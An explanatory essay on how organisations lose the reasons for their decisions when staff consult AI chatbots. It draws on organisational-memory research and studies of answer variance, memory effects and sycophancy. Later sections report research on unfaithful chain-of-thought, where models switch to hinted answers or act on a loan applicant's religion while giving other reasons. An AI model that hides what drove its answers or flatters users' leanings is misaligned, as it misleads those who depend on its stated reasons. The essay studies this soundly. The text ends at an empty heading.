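# How organisations lose track of why they made a decision when AI shapes the reasoning

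## What it means for an organisation to know why it decided

Organisations may have to explain their decisions later to the people affected, to auditors and courts, or to their own staff when a similar case comes up. To do so, they need somebody who remembers the reasons or a document that records them. Office staff now often work out what to decide with the help of AI systems, mostly large language models, which are programs that are trained on vast amounts of text and write replies to what users type. An organisation that works this way can make a decision, stand by it, and later discover that nobody inside it can say why it decided as it did.

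Suppose a small foundation has money for twelve community projects and receives forty applications. Its published guidance gives half the score to benefit to local people and a quarter each to the soundness of the budget and the applicant's experience. A committee of five refuses a youth theatre, and the letter gives the budget as the reason. A year later the theatre wants to apply again and asks what it should change. The chair has left, and the minutes contain only "Not funded: budget unconvincing". On the score sheet, the theatre's budget has the same mark as the budgets of two funded projects. One member thinks she remembers that the real reason was that the foundation had funded another theatre in the same town the year before.

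The foundation's *criteria* are the considerations that it says should settle this kind of decision, and how much each should count. It sets these out in guidance that anyone can look up. Its *criteria in use* are the considerations that actually settle its decisions. If the member's memory is right, they include an unwritten rule against paying for two theatres in one town. A *rationale* explains why the foundation chose one option over the others in a single case, here why it chose twelve other projects over the theatre.

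Nobody can identify the criteria in use from a single refusal. Given a few hundred decisions, a statistician could estimate how much weight each piece of information carried, but for one case the foundation has to rely on the rationale, which can be wrong. The rationale in the letter to the theatre was on file and sounded plausible, but it did not explain why the foundation had accepted two equally weak budgets. An organisation therefore knows why it decided only if someone can produce a rationale and the considerations in it are the ones that decided the case.

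An organisation's stated criteria can differ greatly from the criteria it uses, even when no computer is involved. *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (Brunsson, 1986) describes a Swedish city whose voters wanted large investments but which could afford only one. Before an election, the leading politicians ranked 44 projects and put a school at the top, and during the campaign they said the city would build it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the vote, the same politicians drew up a new list. The school was now second to last, and a project that the city had formally approved before the election was last. The budget, a month later, left out both and included two projects from the top of the new list and two from the bottom. The following year, the city carried out one of the four, a new town hall. Either list would have badly misled someone trying to learn why the city builds what it builds.

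### Where organisations keep the account

*Organisational memory* is what an organisation's people, routines and records retain about its past decisions. The standard reference is a 1991 article by the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson, which more than 300 articles had cited by 2010, according to Anderson and Sun's *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?* Walsh and Ungson's basic definition, as given on the Quotewise page *James P. Walsh*, is stored information from an organisation's past that people can apply to present decisions. Some of this information is in individual recollections and some is in interpretations that members share.

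In the foundation's case, the people are the four remaining committee members and whoever took the minutes. The routines include the scoring procedure and the habit of spreading money around the region, which new members pick up by watching. The records are the score sheet, the minutes and the letter. Each holds a different part of the reason for the decision, but only one person knew the most important part.

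Walsh and Ungson's scheme is theoretical. Ackerman and Halverson point out in *Considering an Organization's Memory* that the article presenting it reports no field data and cites no empirical studies. Its list of places where memory resides (people, archives, procedures, structures, culture) also leaves out an organisation's own databases and paper files, which Ackerman and Halverson attribute to an oversight. A more recent review, *Recent findings on organizational unlearning and intentional forgetting research (2019–2022)*, does list digital storage, along with individuals, teams and routines. It makes a similar criticism, that theory in this field is growing much faster than attempts to test it.

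Ackerman and Halverson spent 18 months studying a telephone hotline that answered staff questions about benefits and personnel rules at a Silicon Valley company. Agents had to start forming an answer within 45 to 60 seconds of picking up. In one videotaped call, an employee could not get a discount on glasses because the provider did not list her as covered. In the opening exchanges alone, the agent used three software systems, the telephone system and a piece of scrap paper, on which she carried a number from one terminal to another. Ackerman and Halverson found many small stores of information but no single one that could be called the company's memory, and much of the agent's skill lay in knowing which to use. The agent was looking for a fact, whether the employee had coverage. A reason is harder to look up, because a later reader has to know what the words on file meant to the people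 who wrote them.

Accounts get lost in more than one way. *Learning About the Sins of Organizational Memory* (Van Stijn and Wensley, 2007) draws on earlier work on organisational forgetting to distinguish *memory decay*, in which an organisation loses something it once held, from *failure to capture*, in which new knowledge never enters its memory. The foundation's memory decayed when its chair left. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* describes the same mechanism for institutions generally, with members taking their knowledge of how things work with them when they go. The minute-taker's reduction of twenty minutes of argument to four words was a failure to capture. An account can also survive where nobody looks for it. *Through Internet and Friends* reports an interview with a civil servant in the Swedish city of Malmö, who described searching for something and finding, by pure accident,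 that the municipality had investigated the same case ten years before and had a report on it.

In each of these failures, somebody had worked out the reasons for the decision, and the organisation later lost them. Van Stijn and Wensley, in an openly speculative paper, draw on the psychologist Daniel Schacter to raise an earlier problem, which is that people are unlikely to remember what they barely attended to. If a committee member accepts a recommendation after a quick skim, she has done very little reasoning for even careful filing to preserve.

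### What makes a system's reasoning hard to see

*Opacity* is the difficulty of seeing the reasoning behind a system's output. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) gives the best-known classification. It covers systems that sort and rank people or things, such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring, and separates three sources of opacity that call for different remedies.

The first source of opacity is secrecy, where a company or state agency knows how its system works but doesn't disclose it. If the foundation bought a program that scores applications, the vendor might refuse to reveal the formula, though a contract or court order could in principle force it to. The second is what Burrell calls technical illiteracy, where the code is available but the people who need to understand it cannot read it. Training them helps, as does hiring someone who can read it. The third is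 the way the model itself works. A machine-learning system derives its own rules from data, and at the scale where such systems become useful, those rules may not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a reason. An engineer with access to every number in the model could still be unable to tell the theatre why it scored 61.

In all of Burrell's examples the system does the classifying. In a fourth situation, now common in offices, the system only provides advice and a person signs the decision. A committee member pastes the theatre's application into a chatbot, asks for its main weaknesses and reads the reply. At the meeting she says that the budget looks unconvincing. The others nod, and the committee votes. On paper, five people made the decision by the same procedure the committee used ten years ago.

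The remedies for Burrell's sources of opacity do little for the foundation here. Even if the chatbot's developer published everything and some future technique could trace precisely why the model picked out the budget, that would explain the chatbot's reply but not why the committee refused the theatre. The refusal depends on what the member took from the reply, what she would have thought without it, and whether the others had looked at the budget themselves. She may not be able to separate these factors herself. And since the chatbot had no formal role, nobody had reason to record that she had used it.

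### The objection that reasons always came afterwards

The strongest objection to the idea that AI makes organisations lose track of why they made a decision is that they never knew. This objection rests on a respectable body of research that is decades older than chatbots.

Feldman and March's *Information in organizations as signal and symbol* (1981) draws on empirical studies to argue that organisations gather more information than they use and keep asking for more. They would not do this if they decided by weighing consequences and collected information only when it was worth the expense. The paper attributes the pattern to social norms that make the use of information highly symbolic. A thick file signals that competent people have acted properly, whether or not anyone read it. Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012), a blog post on the paper, lists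 habits that include collecting information after a decision has been made and keeping only what supports it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Is Decision-Based Evidence Making Necessarily Bad?* similarly reports that evidence feeds into managers' decisions less often than the business press suggests, and that it sometimes serves merely to support those decisions.

Brunsson goes further and argues that reasoning backwards can be useful. In his account, an organisation that needs its members to act together does better if it considers one or two options, describes mainly their good consequences, and adapts its goals to the option it prefers. Weighing many alternatives fairly creates doubt, which makes it harder for members to act together.

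Starbuck (1983), in *Organizations as Action Generators*, takes the most radical position, arguing that organisations mostly do what they are already set up to do and then invent problems for those actions to solve. In a sequence he adapts from Hewitt and Hall, people talk until they agree on a cure, then settle on a core problem that the cure would solve, then build a theory connecting the two. His main example is Facit, a Swedish maker of office machines with 14,000 employees in 1970, whose managers had built the company around mechanical calculators. When electronic calculators arrived, the managers treated them as a "competitive threat", a problem they had always had and had always met by making mechanical calculators better and cheaper. Demand for mechanical calculators collapsed and the board sold the firm. The new managers found that customers wanted at least three times as many typewriters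 as Facit could make. Starbuck adds that people remember what justifies an action more readily than what makes it look foolish.

His claim that real problem-solving accounts for only "a very small percentage" of what organisations do is a judgement, not based on a count. Much of his evidence comes from firms in crisis, where bad reasoning is to be expected, and many of his examples are routines, like starting the production line on a Tuesday morning or holding the annual picnic. Some decisions do require a real choice, as when a committee has forty applications and money for twelve. His general point still stands, since many files contain reasons written to fit a conclusion that somebody had already reached.

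Even when the reasons came after the decision, somebody who had worked through the case still had to write them. Suppose the committee refused the theatre's application on a hunch and found the budget argument afterwards. A member still had to open the application and find a fault that colleagues who had read the same papers would accept. That member could answer a follow-up question from the theatre, and another member could object that two of the successful projects had the same fault.

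Psychology offers some support for this. Cushman (2019), in *Rationalization is rational*, accepts that people often act first and then concoct the beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible. He suggests that this habit is useful because working out what would have justified an act can reveal information that less deliberate mental processes had picked up. A member's unease about the theatre may have been a response to a real mismatch between its staffing plan and its costs, which she put into words only when she had to write the letter. The theory applies only partly to a committee's letter, because it is about individual minds and the letter is also a piece of diplomacy.

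Other findings weaken the reply further. Simon (2004) describes research by Holyoak and Simon in which people had to decide a difficult, ambiguous case. They ended up highly confident, and once they had decided, they had trouble recalling how they had first assessed the considerations. Most of the shift in their assessments happened before they committed to a decision, so the new view was part of reaching the decision and not only a justification added afterwards. Working through a case therefore gives a person knowledge of it and the ability to defend or correct a rationale, but much less assurance that the rationale identifies what determined the decision.

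The reply also doesn't help when the person signing never worked through the case. Directors have always signed recommendations drafted by human assistants, but the assistant had read the file, and anyone who wanted the reasons could ask. If a language model wrote the draft and nobody else studied the papers, there is nobody to ask. Writing reasons used to require some knowledge of the case, even from people who wrote them in bad faith. It no longer does, because a language model can produce a fluent paragraph for either outcome.

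### From the question to the lost account

The loss usually starts in routine work. An employee asks an AI system a question, and a colleague with a similar case words it differently and gets a different answer. The employee adopts the answer she got and records the reasons that came with it, or better-sounding ones from the organisation's guidance, though these may not be what persuaded her. After some months without obvious trouble, people check less and begin to justify decisions by saying that the system agreed, rather than that they followed the procedure. With less practice, staff also gradually become worse at reconstructing the reasoning themselves, which is known as skill erosion. The file fills up with clear, well-written conclusions, but when an applicant, a judge or a member of parliament asks why a decision was made, the organisation may never have had an account of its reasons.

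Researchers have studied these steps separately. Some observed professionals at work in a hospital or a bank, while others ran experiments on language models or the people using them. No study appears to have followed one organisation through the whole sequence, so the order is an inference from these separate studies. An organisation could well go through only some of the steps, for instance by losing skills while keeping excellent notes. To test the whole sequence, researchers would have to save what staff asked and what the system replied on the day of each decision, then ask the same people a year later why they had decided as they did.

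## How colleagues get different answers to the same question

Colleagues who follow the same guidelines reach different decisions even without AI, and the differences are usually larger than their managers expect. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this *noise*, meaning unwanted variation between professional judgements that ought to agree. Organisations can measure it with a noise audit, which compares many employees' separate judgements of the same case. *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a strategy+business review of their book, reports that at one insurance company the median difference between underwriters' prices for identical policies was 55%, and between adjusters' payouts for identical claims it was 43%. When the three researchers asked 828 executives how much expert judgements would vary, the median guess was 10%. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding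 the alarm on system noise*, Sibony recounts that analysts at an investment firm differed by 44% on average when they valued the same company from the same accounts.

Committees can also reach different decisions about the same work. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separately staffed committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, according to *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026).

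Kahneman and his co-authors divide noise into three components. *Level noise* comes from some people being consistently harsher or more generous than others. *Occasion noise* comes from a person judging the same file differently on different days. *Pattern noise* comes from people weighing the items in a file differently, and so ranking the same cases in different orders. In the Contagious interview *Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony on the blind spots of judgement*, Kahneman puts most emphasis on pattern noise. He also recommends rules and algorithms as a cure for noise in general, because they always give the same answer to the same problem.

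Unlike a scoring formula, a chatbot can give colleagues different answers to the same question. Its answer can depend on a random draw, the wording of the question, any attached files, what the product has stored about the user, which model is running, and which way the user seems to lean. Researchers have mostly measured these influences one at a time.

### What changes the answer

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can produce different replies. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 310 refund, warranty and claim requests four times each, along with the written policy. The model approved 65 of the requests in some runs and refused them in others. The researchers wrote the requests themselves,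 so this share is weak evidence about a real caseload.

Models give more consistent answers on other tasks. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model marked the same geometry exams several times, using 28 yes-or-no criteria. In 67.5% of comparisons between two rounds of marking, a student got the same total out of 40, and in 23% the totals differed by more than a point. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations answered questions about responsibility in healthcare ten times each. The typical configuration gave its most common answer in 63% to 84% of trials, depending on the question.

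The wording of a question can change an AI model's advice more often than random variation does. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about treatments, investments, careers and legal claims. They described the same odds in two ways, for instance as a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of not succeeding. Across seven models, the recommendation moved between yes, no and uncertain in 32.4% of cases, but it reversed between yes and no in only 0.63%. Most often, a model that was uncertain under the positive wording advised against the action under the negative one. When three of the models answered the same wording repeatedly, with the randomness setting at zero, 7.1% of pairs of answers still disagreed. Stating both probabilities in the question reduced the disagreement between wordings to about that level.

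Superficial differences in style have less effect, at least on stronger models. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) reports that informal fillers and similar changes flipped about 2% of a GPT model's verdicts and about 12% of a Llama model's.

Staff may also attach past decisions to a question to keep the new decision consistent with them. Yao and colleagues tested this with the 65 requests that DeepSeek had decided both ways. In one, a guest wants a refund from Airbnb because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that do not work but excludes minor inconveniences. With no past cases attached, the model approved the refund in three of six attempts. With three similar but weaker cases attached, all marked as denied, it never approved the refund. With the same three cases marked as approved, it approved the refund every time. Over all 65 requests,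 changing the marks from denied to approved raised the approval rate by 39 percentage points. An instruction not to rely on past decisions reduced the effect only to 29 points.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. Ten minutes of hot water seemed a small complaint next to guests who had no running water at all, and approvals fell. With the marks removed, Yao and colleagues found this contrast in all six Claude and GPT models they tested, at 13 to 41 points. The models reacted less uniformly to the marks. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, moved 28 points towards them, while the much larger Claude Opus 5.5 showed no detectable movement. Two colleagues who each attach a few reasonable precedents could therefore get opposite decisions on a close call. Clear cases may be much less sensitive. In a sample of 40 of these requests, human annotators judged that the policy did not directly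 settle 35.

Saved memory brings in information that the employee may not know is there. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can now keep information about a user between conversations, according to *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026). *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) explains that ChatGPT stores some facts because users ask it to and others because the system infers they may be useful later.

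These notes can affect unrelated work. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's private habits, such as always buying the cheapest option or hating to wait, and then set them professional tasks. In one scenario, the user skims novels, and the model must choose between a quick and a comprehensive check before merging a large product catalogue. With such memories, the models changed 38% to 83% of the critical settings for the worse, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories. The researchers had refined the scenarios to maximise the effect, so these are worst cases. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) attributes similar problems to a general tendency of models to reuse and extend whatever text they are given, relevant or not.

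Users also reveal which way they lean, and models tend to agree with them, which researchers call *sycophancy*. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares how seven models judged a post on its own with how they replied to the person who wrote it. The replies were more agreeable or more non-committal. When people asked whether they had behaved badly and the models' verdict shifted, it usually went from blaming them to clearing them, although models rarely went from disagreeing with an opinion to endorsing it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that a chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning than if it opposed it. A grants officer who mentions that an application looks weak will probably read more about its weaknesses than a colleague who mentions liking it.

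None of these figures shows whether staff who use chatbots disagree more than staff who don't. The underwriters set prices, while many of the models had to approve or refuse, often in cases that researchers had selected or built to bring out an effect. A fair comparison would need a noise audit of the same office with and without the chatbot.

### Measuring whether two deciders use the same criteria

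Two different answers to one case show that the deciders disagree, but not why. Psychologists who study expert judgement have a method for finding out, the *lens model*, which goes back to work by Egon Brunswik in the 1950s. It treats a judgement as a weighted sum of the pieces of information in the file, which psychologists call cues:

J = β0 + Σ βi Ci

Here J is the judgement, Ci is the value of cue i, and βi is the weight the decider gives that cue. The constant β0 reflects how lenient the decider is before looking at any cue. A researcher collects many decisions, records the cues in each file, and uses regression to find the weights that best reproduce the decisions. The result is the decider's *decision policy*. The researcher doesn't need to ask for reasons, so the method works equally well for a judge, a bank or a language model.

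The equation also separates the kinds of noise. Level noise appears as a difference in β0 and pattern noise as a difference in the βi. Occasion noise is part of what the weights don't explain.

To compare two policies, a researcher can treat each set of weights as a vector and take the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine is 1 if both deciders weight the cues in the same proportions, 0 if their weights are unrelated, and −1 if they are exactly opposed. It leaves out β0, so two deciders can have a cosine of 1 even if one approves far more applicants.

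Take an organisation that scores applicants on need, track record and cost, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. Two of its officers, Dana and Luis, rely on AI assistants. Dana's assistant in effect uses weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and Luis's uses 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Each vector has a length of √0.46. The product of Dana's weights with the organisation's is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.37, so the cosine is 0.37 / 0.46, or 0.80. For Luis it is 0.21 / 0.46, or 0.46. If an applicant gets 1 for each criterion on which they are strong and 0 for the others, the decisions look like this:

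| Applicant is strong on | Organisation's policy | Dana's assistant | Luis's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.0, approve | 1.0, approve | 1.0, approve |
| Need only | 0.6, approve | 0.3, refuse | 0.1, refuse |
| Track record only | 0.3, refuse | 0.6, approve | 0.3, refuse |
| Need and track record | 0.9, approve | 0.9, approve | 0.4, refuse |
| Need and cost | 0.7, approve | 0.4, refuse | 0.7, approve |

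If most applicants are strong on everything or on nothing, the three policies will agree nearly all the time. They differ on mixed cases, such as an applicant who is strong only on need. That applicant should get the money, but both assistants recommend refusal. Dana and Luis could compare notes and find they agree, although neither has followed the policy.

Counting correct decisions would not reveal much either. Each assistant matches the organisation on four of the eight possible combinations of strong and weak marks. A manager who checked one file for each combination would rate the assistants as equally good, although Dana's weights are much closer to the official ones.

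### Human rights rulings and credit files

In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) applied this method to real institutions. They started with 1,000 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights on Article 6, the right to a fair trial. The court had found a violation in half of them. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, coded each case into 45 yes-or-no features, such as delay and access to a lawyer. Weller and Barkett used the rulings to estimate how much weight the court gave each feature. They then had ten language models decide the same cases and estimated each model's weights in the same way.

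Before the models received any guidance, the cosine between their priorities and the court's ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. GPT-5.4-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and the full-sized GPT-5.4 all scored above 0.82. Mistral Large, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored close to zero, and GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest version of GPT-5.4, scored lowest. Someone choosing between mini and nano, which belong to the same product family, would therefore get either roughly the court's priorities or slightly opposed ones. Neither price nor results on general benchmarks predicted which models would be close to the court. Across all models and prompts, models with a higher cosine also tended to decide more cases as the court had, with a correlation of 0.85.

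Weller and Barkett then told the models the court's policy by describing each feature as a strong, moderate or weak indicator. This raised GPT-5.4-nano's cosine by 0.91 and Claude Haiku's by 0.68, while the models that were already close barely changed. In another test, they showed each model how its weights differed from the court's and asked it to correct itself. Haiku improved by about as much as before, but Grok's cosine fell by 0.35.

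The second study used 1,000 German consumer credit files from a dataset published in 1994, each with 20 cues such as loan duration, credit history and employment. Five models decided whether to approve each applicant, and Weller and Barkett compared the results on 600 files, half with good ratings and half with bad ones. DeepSeek approved 5.5% of these applicants, Claude Haiku 9.2%, Grok 37.5%, GPT-5.4-nano 50.5% and GPT-5.4-mini 68%. Yet DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini were about equally accurate, at 52.5% and 48.3%. When half the files are good and half are bad, a model that refuses nearly everyone is right about half the time, and so is one that approves two thirds of applicants without distinguishing good from bad.

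Each model still applied a fairly consistent policy. A regression on the cues predicted each model's own decisions with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.94. The AUC is the probability that the regression ranks a randomly chosen approved file above a randomly chosen refused one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. But no model's cosine with the bank exceeded 0.06.

Telling the models the bank's policy helped only a little. All five moved towards it, by between 0.01 and 0.24, but none got above 0.21. On average they gave more weight to the current account, the length of the loan and the amount, as the bank had. They did not follow the bank in using sex and marital status or foreign-worker status, and four of the five gave foreign-worker status less weight than before. Modern anti-discrimination law restricts using such attributes, so a closer match would not necessarily have been an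 improvement. Weller and Barkett cannot tell whether the models were resisting discrimination or were unable to adopt an arbitrary policy. When the researchers told Grok that it approved fewer applicants than the bank had, it then approved 99.5%.

These results show that models can apply very different policies to the same files, but they are a weak guide to what happens in a particular office. Several of the models were small and cheap, and have since been replaced by newer ones. All five performed so badly on credit that some of their failure to follow the bank may be failure at the task itself. A linear formula also misses combinations, such as a delay that matters only if the defendant was in custody, and it captured the court's reasoning only roughly, with an AUC of 0.71. GPT-5.4-mini coded the features, which may have helped its own score. The models also stood in for employees, who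 might overrule a suggestion or never ask for one. On the other hand, the results may understate the differences between colleagues, because each model saw the cases in a standard format, without the variation in wording, attachments and saved memory that colleagues would add.

### Asking in advance what the answer depends on

Estimating a decision policy takes hundreds of decisions. It would be much easier to ask the model beforehand what its answer will depend on, so that staff could settle those points first. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this works.

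They define a *crux* as a sub-question to which repeated runs of a model give different answers, and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. Suppose a model is forecasting whether an airline will go bankrupt. How much a rival's recent bankruptcy matters is a crux if the runs differ on it and the answer could change the forecast. The airline's cash is not a crux if every run makes the same assumption about it, however much each run writes on the subject. Because a crux depends on how answers vary across runs, nobody can identify one with certainty from a single answer.

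Reber and colleagues used forecasts of 59 games in a US college basketball tournament, with nine runs per game, and of 15 events on the forecasting site Metaculus, with about 30 runs per event. They asked a model to name the cruxes in advance, then compared finished forecasts in pairs to find where the two took different sides. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one crux named in advance was whether free throws would be decisive. One found by comparing the forecasts was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

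To score the predictions, they pooled both lists of cruxes, grouped those about the same thing, and calculated the share of groups that contained items from both lists. This was 13% for basketball and 40% for Metaculus. They then shuffled the list labels at random to see how much the lists would overlap if they were two samples from the same pool, and got 39% and 71%. The shortfall means that the points the model predicted would matter were systematically different from the points on which its forecasts split, not that guessing would have done better.

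Reading one finished forecast worked better, but in basketball the cruxes from a single run still covered only 29% of those found by comparing all nine. The study relied largely on small models, and for Metaculus the model that named cruxes in advance had not seen the web searches behind the forecasts. The scoring also counts every crux equally, so some of the missed ones may have been trivial. Forecasts answer a definite question with a number, and nobody yet knows whether the result carries over to open-ended decisions such as grants. Still, an employee who has only one reply, even one that lists its key considerations, has limited evidence about what would have changed it.

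### Whether AI makes colleagues more alike

Many people worry about the opposite problem, that everyone who uses AI will end up with the same answer, and there is good evidence for some convergence. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included investing, sharing money and estimating a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes first. People who leaned in opposite directions made clearly different choices without the chatbot. Talking to it shrank that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, even though it favoured each person's own side. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would grow. Instructing the chatbot to be even more supportive reduced the convergence, but did not push the groups further apart than they were without AI.

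The experiment removed several differences that exist between colleagues. Participants started from a ready-made opening message that they could edit, and the chatbots worked from standard instructions, without the user's own files or past conversations. The measure also compares the averages of two groups, so it does not show whether two people who leaned the same way got more similar answers.

Convergence and noise can also occur together. Arbuzov models each judge's error as a lasting bias, part of which colleagues may share, plus noise that is new at every judgement. If k judges average their scores, and the varying part of their biases has variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance that remains is:

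σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ) / k]

A larger panel reduces only the second term, the independent noise. With a correlation of 0.9, twelve judges remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would, while their independent noise falls to 29% of one judge's. Colleagues who all use the same model may be in a similar position. They share any bias the model has, but each words the question differently and gets a separate random draw from the model. Over a year, their decisions could look more alike on average, while close calls still depended on who opened the file.

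Even when colleagues agree, they may not be applying the organisation's criteria. Dana and Luis, for example, fully agreed about the applicant who was strong only on need.

### Why nobody notices

A team normally divides its files, so only one officer asks the question about each case and gets one answer. The answer comes with reasons, and nothing in it shows that a colleague would have received a different one. The Conversation reports Kahneman's point that noise is visible only in statistics, which makes it harder to think about than bias and less likely to be discussed. Sometimes it is discovered by accident, and *Noise*, by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, describes a financial services firm whose longtime customer mistakenly submitted the same application file to two offices. The quotes differed so much that the customer went to a competitor.

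An officer who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask again, but saved memory may make the second answer misleadingly similar to the first. *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun et al., 2026) put open-ended questions to six models ten times each, with and without memories drawn from real conversations. Memory reduced the variety of answers by about a third. All ten answers were effectively the same in roughly 34% of cases with memory, compared with 6% without. This suggests that asking repeatedly from one account is a poor test of what a colleague would get, although the study did not compare different users and so does not show that their answers diverge.

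People also don't expect disagreement. Kahneman told Contagious that we are each convinced that we are in direct contact with the truth, an attitude psychologists call naive realism. Chatbots may strengthen this attitude, since participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were more confident in their decisions after talking to one.

Meetings often hide these differences. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that a case conference would be an ideal noise audit if everyone studied the material and reached a judgement independently beforehand. Usually, though, one person prepares the case and gives the others something to agree on. If that person has used a chatbot, as the foundation's committee member did with the theatre's application, the others never find out how it would have answered their own questions.

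## How the reasons given come apart from the reasons that decided

The chatbot may have singled out the theatre's budget because of something else in the committee member's message. By the time the theatre asks for an explanation, she may believe that she spotted the problem herself. Whoever wrote the letter may have chosen the budget because it is an easy reason to give an applicant. Each of these steps can move the stated reason further from the actual reason for the decision.

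### The reasons a model writes down

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This reasoning is a *faithful explanation* if it matches what produced the answer and doesn't merely sound plausible. Reading it is a poor way to judge whether it is faithful, since an invented reason can look just like a true one. Researchers therefore change something in the question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the reasoning mentions what they changed.

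*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives a short history of such tests. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The features influenced the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut explanations short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer would change. The results varied greatly between tasks, and on some tasks the written reasoning had little effect on the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues planted hints in exam questions for two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

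Young repeated this experiment with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints that pointed to a wrong option. One hint attributed that option to a Stanford professor, another to the model's own answer in an earlier conversation, and a third to someone who had broken into the answer key. If a model switched to the hinted option, Young treated the hint as the cause. Young then used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the written reasoning had openly relied on the hint.

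The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where they switched answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5% of the time. Office staff routinely supply information like the last two, for instance when they mention what a senior colleague thinks or use a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations.

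Users may see even less than these figures suggest, because many products separate the reasoning from the final answer. Young searched the reasoning texts and the final answers for keywords connected with the hint, and found at least one in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. A more mundane possibility is that answers to multiple-choice questions are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, an employee who copies only the final answer into a file will usually leave out any mention of the hint.

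The exact percentages deserve little weight. A second method of judging, which combined keywords with a panel of three other models, gave a rate of 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor hint. For DeepSeek-R1, Young measured 74.8%, while Chen and colleagues measured 39%. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser definition of acknowledgement. Each question was also run only once with each hint, so some switches may have been due to chance. But by either method, every model sometimes switched to the hinted answer and gave other reasons for it.

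### Loan files that differ by one sentence

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) had seven models screen job candidates, loan applications and university applicants. These tasks are closer to the decisions organisations make than exam questions with planted hints are. The study looked for factors that shifted the models' decisions but that the models rarely gave as reasons.

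A language model first read 30 of the files for each task and proposed factors that might matter, such as gender, religion or a formal writing style. For each factor, it then produced two versions of a file, one that strengthened the factor and one that removed or reversed it. The model under test decided both. If D+ is the number of files that it approved only in the first version, D− the number that it approved only in the second, and N the number of files, the size of the effect is:

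Δ = (D+ − D−) / N

The comparison excludes files that received the same decision in both versions. Arcuschin and colleagues reported an *unverbalised bias* if D+ and D− differed by more than chance would explain and the model cited the factor in at most 30% of the cases where its decision flipped. They use "bias" for any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair.

Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It reasoned in the rejection that the applicant's debt relative to income was too serious to overlook, and in the approval that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It did not mention religion in either case. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses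 where the decision flipped.

A reviewer who saw only one of these two files would have had no reason to object. The debt, like the theatre's budget, was real, and a cautious lender might well refuse a loan because of it.

In the hiring task, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names, mostly by 3 to 5 points, without citing gender or race as a reason. Three models favoured loan applicants whose English seemed better. Grok 4.1 Fast had few unverbalised biases, partly because it mentioned applicants' backgrounds so often. In loan cases it would mention a person's background and call it irrelevant, which the method counts as citing the factor. A model can therefore score well on this measure by calling a factor irrelevant even when that factor influenced its decision.

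To check the method, the researchers gave one model secret instructions to favour certain applicants, and the method detected 85% of these biases. It can only find factors that a language model proposes, and rewriting a file may change more than intended. The effects are also small, so most decisions probably did not depend on these factors. The stated reasons may often have been the real ones, but nobody can tell from a single file whether they were.

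### Predicting, justifying and explaining

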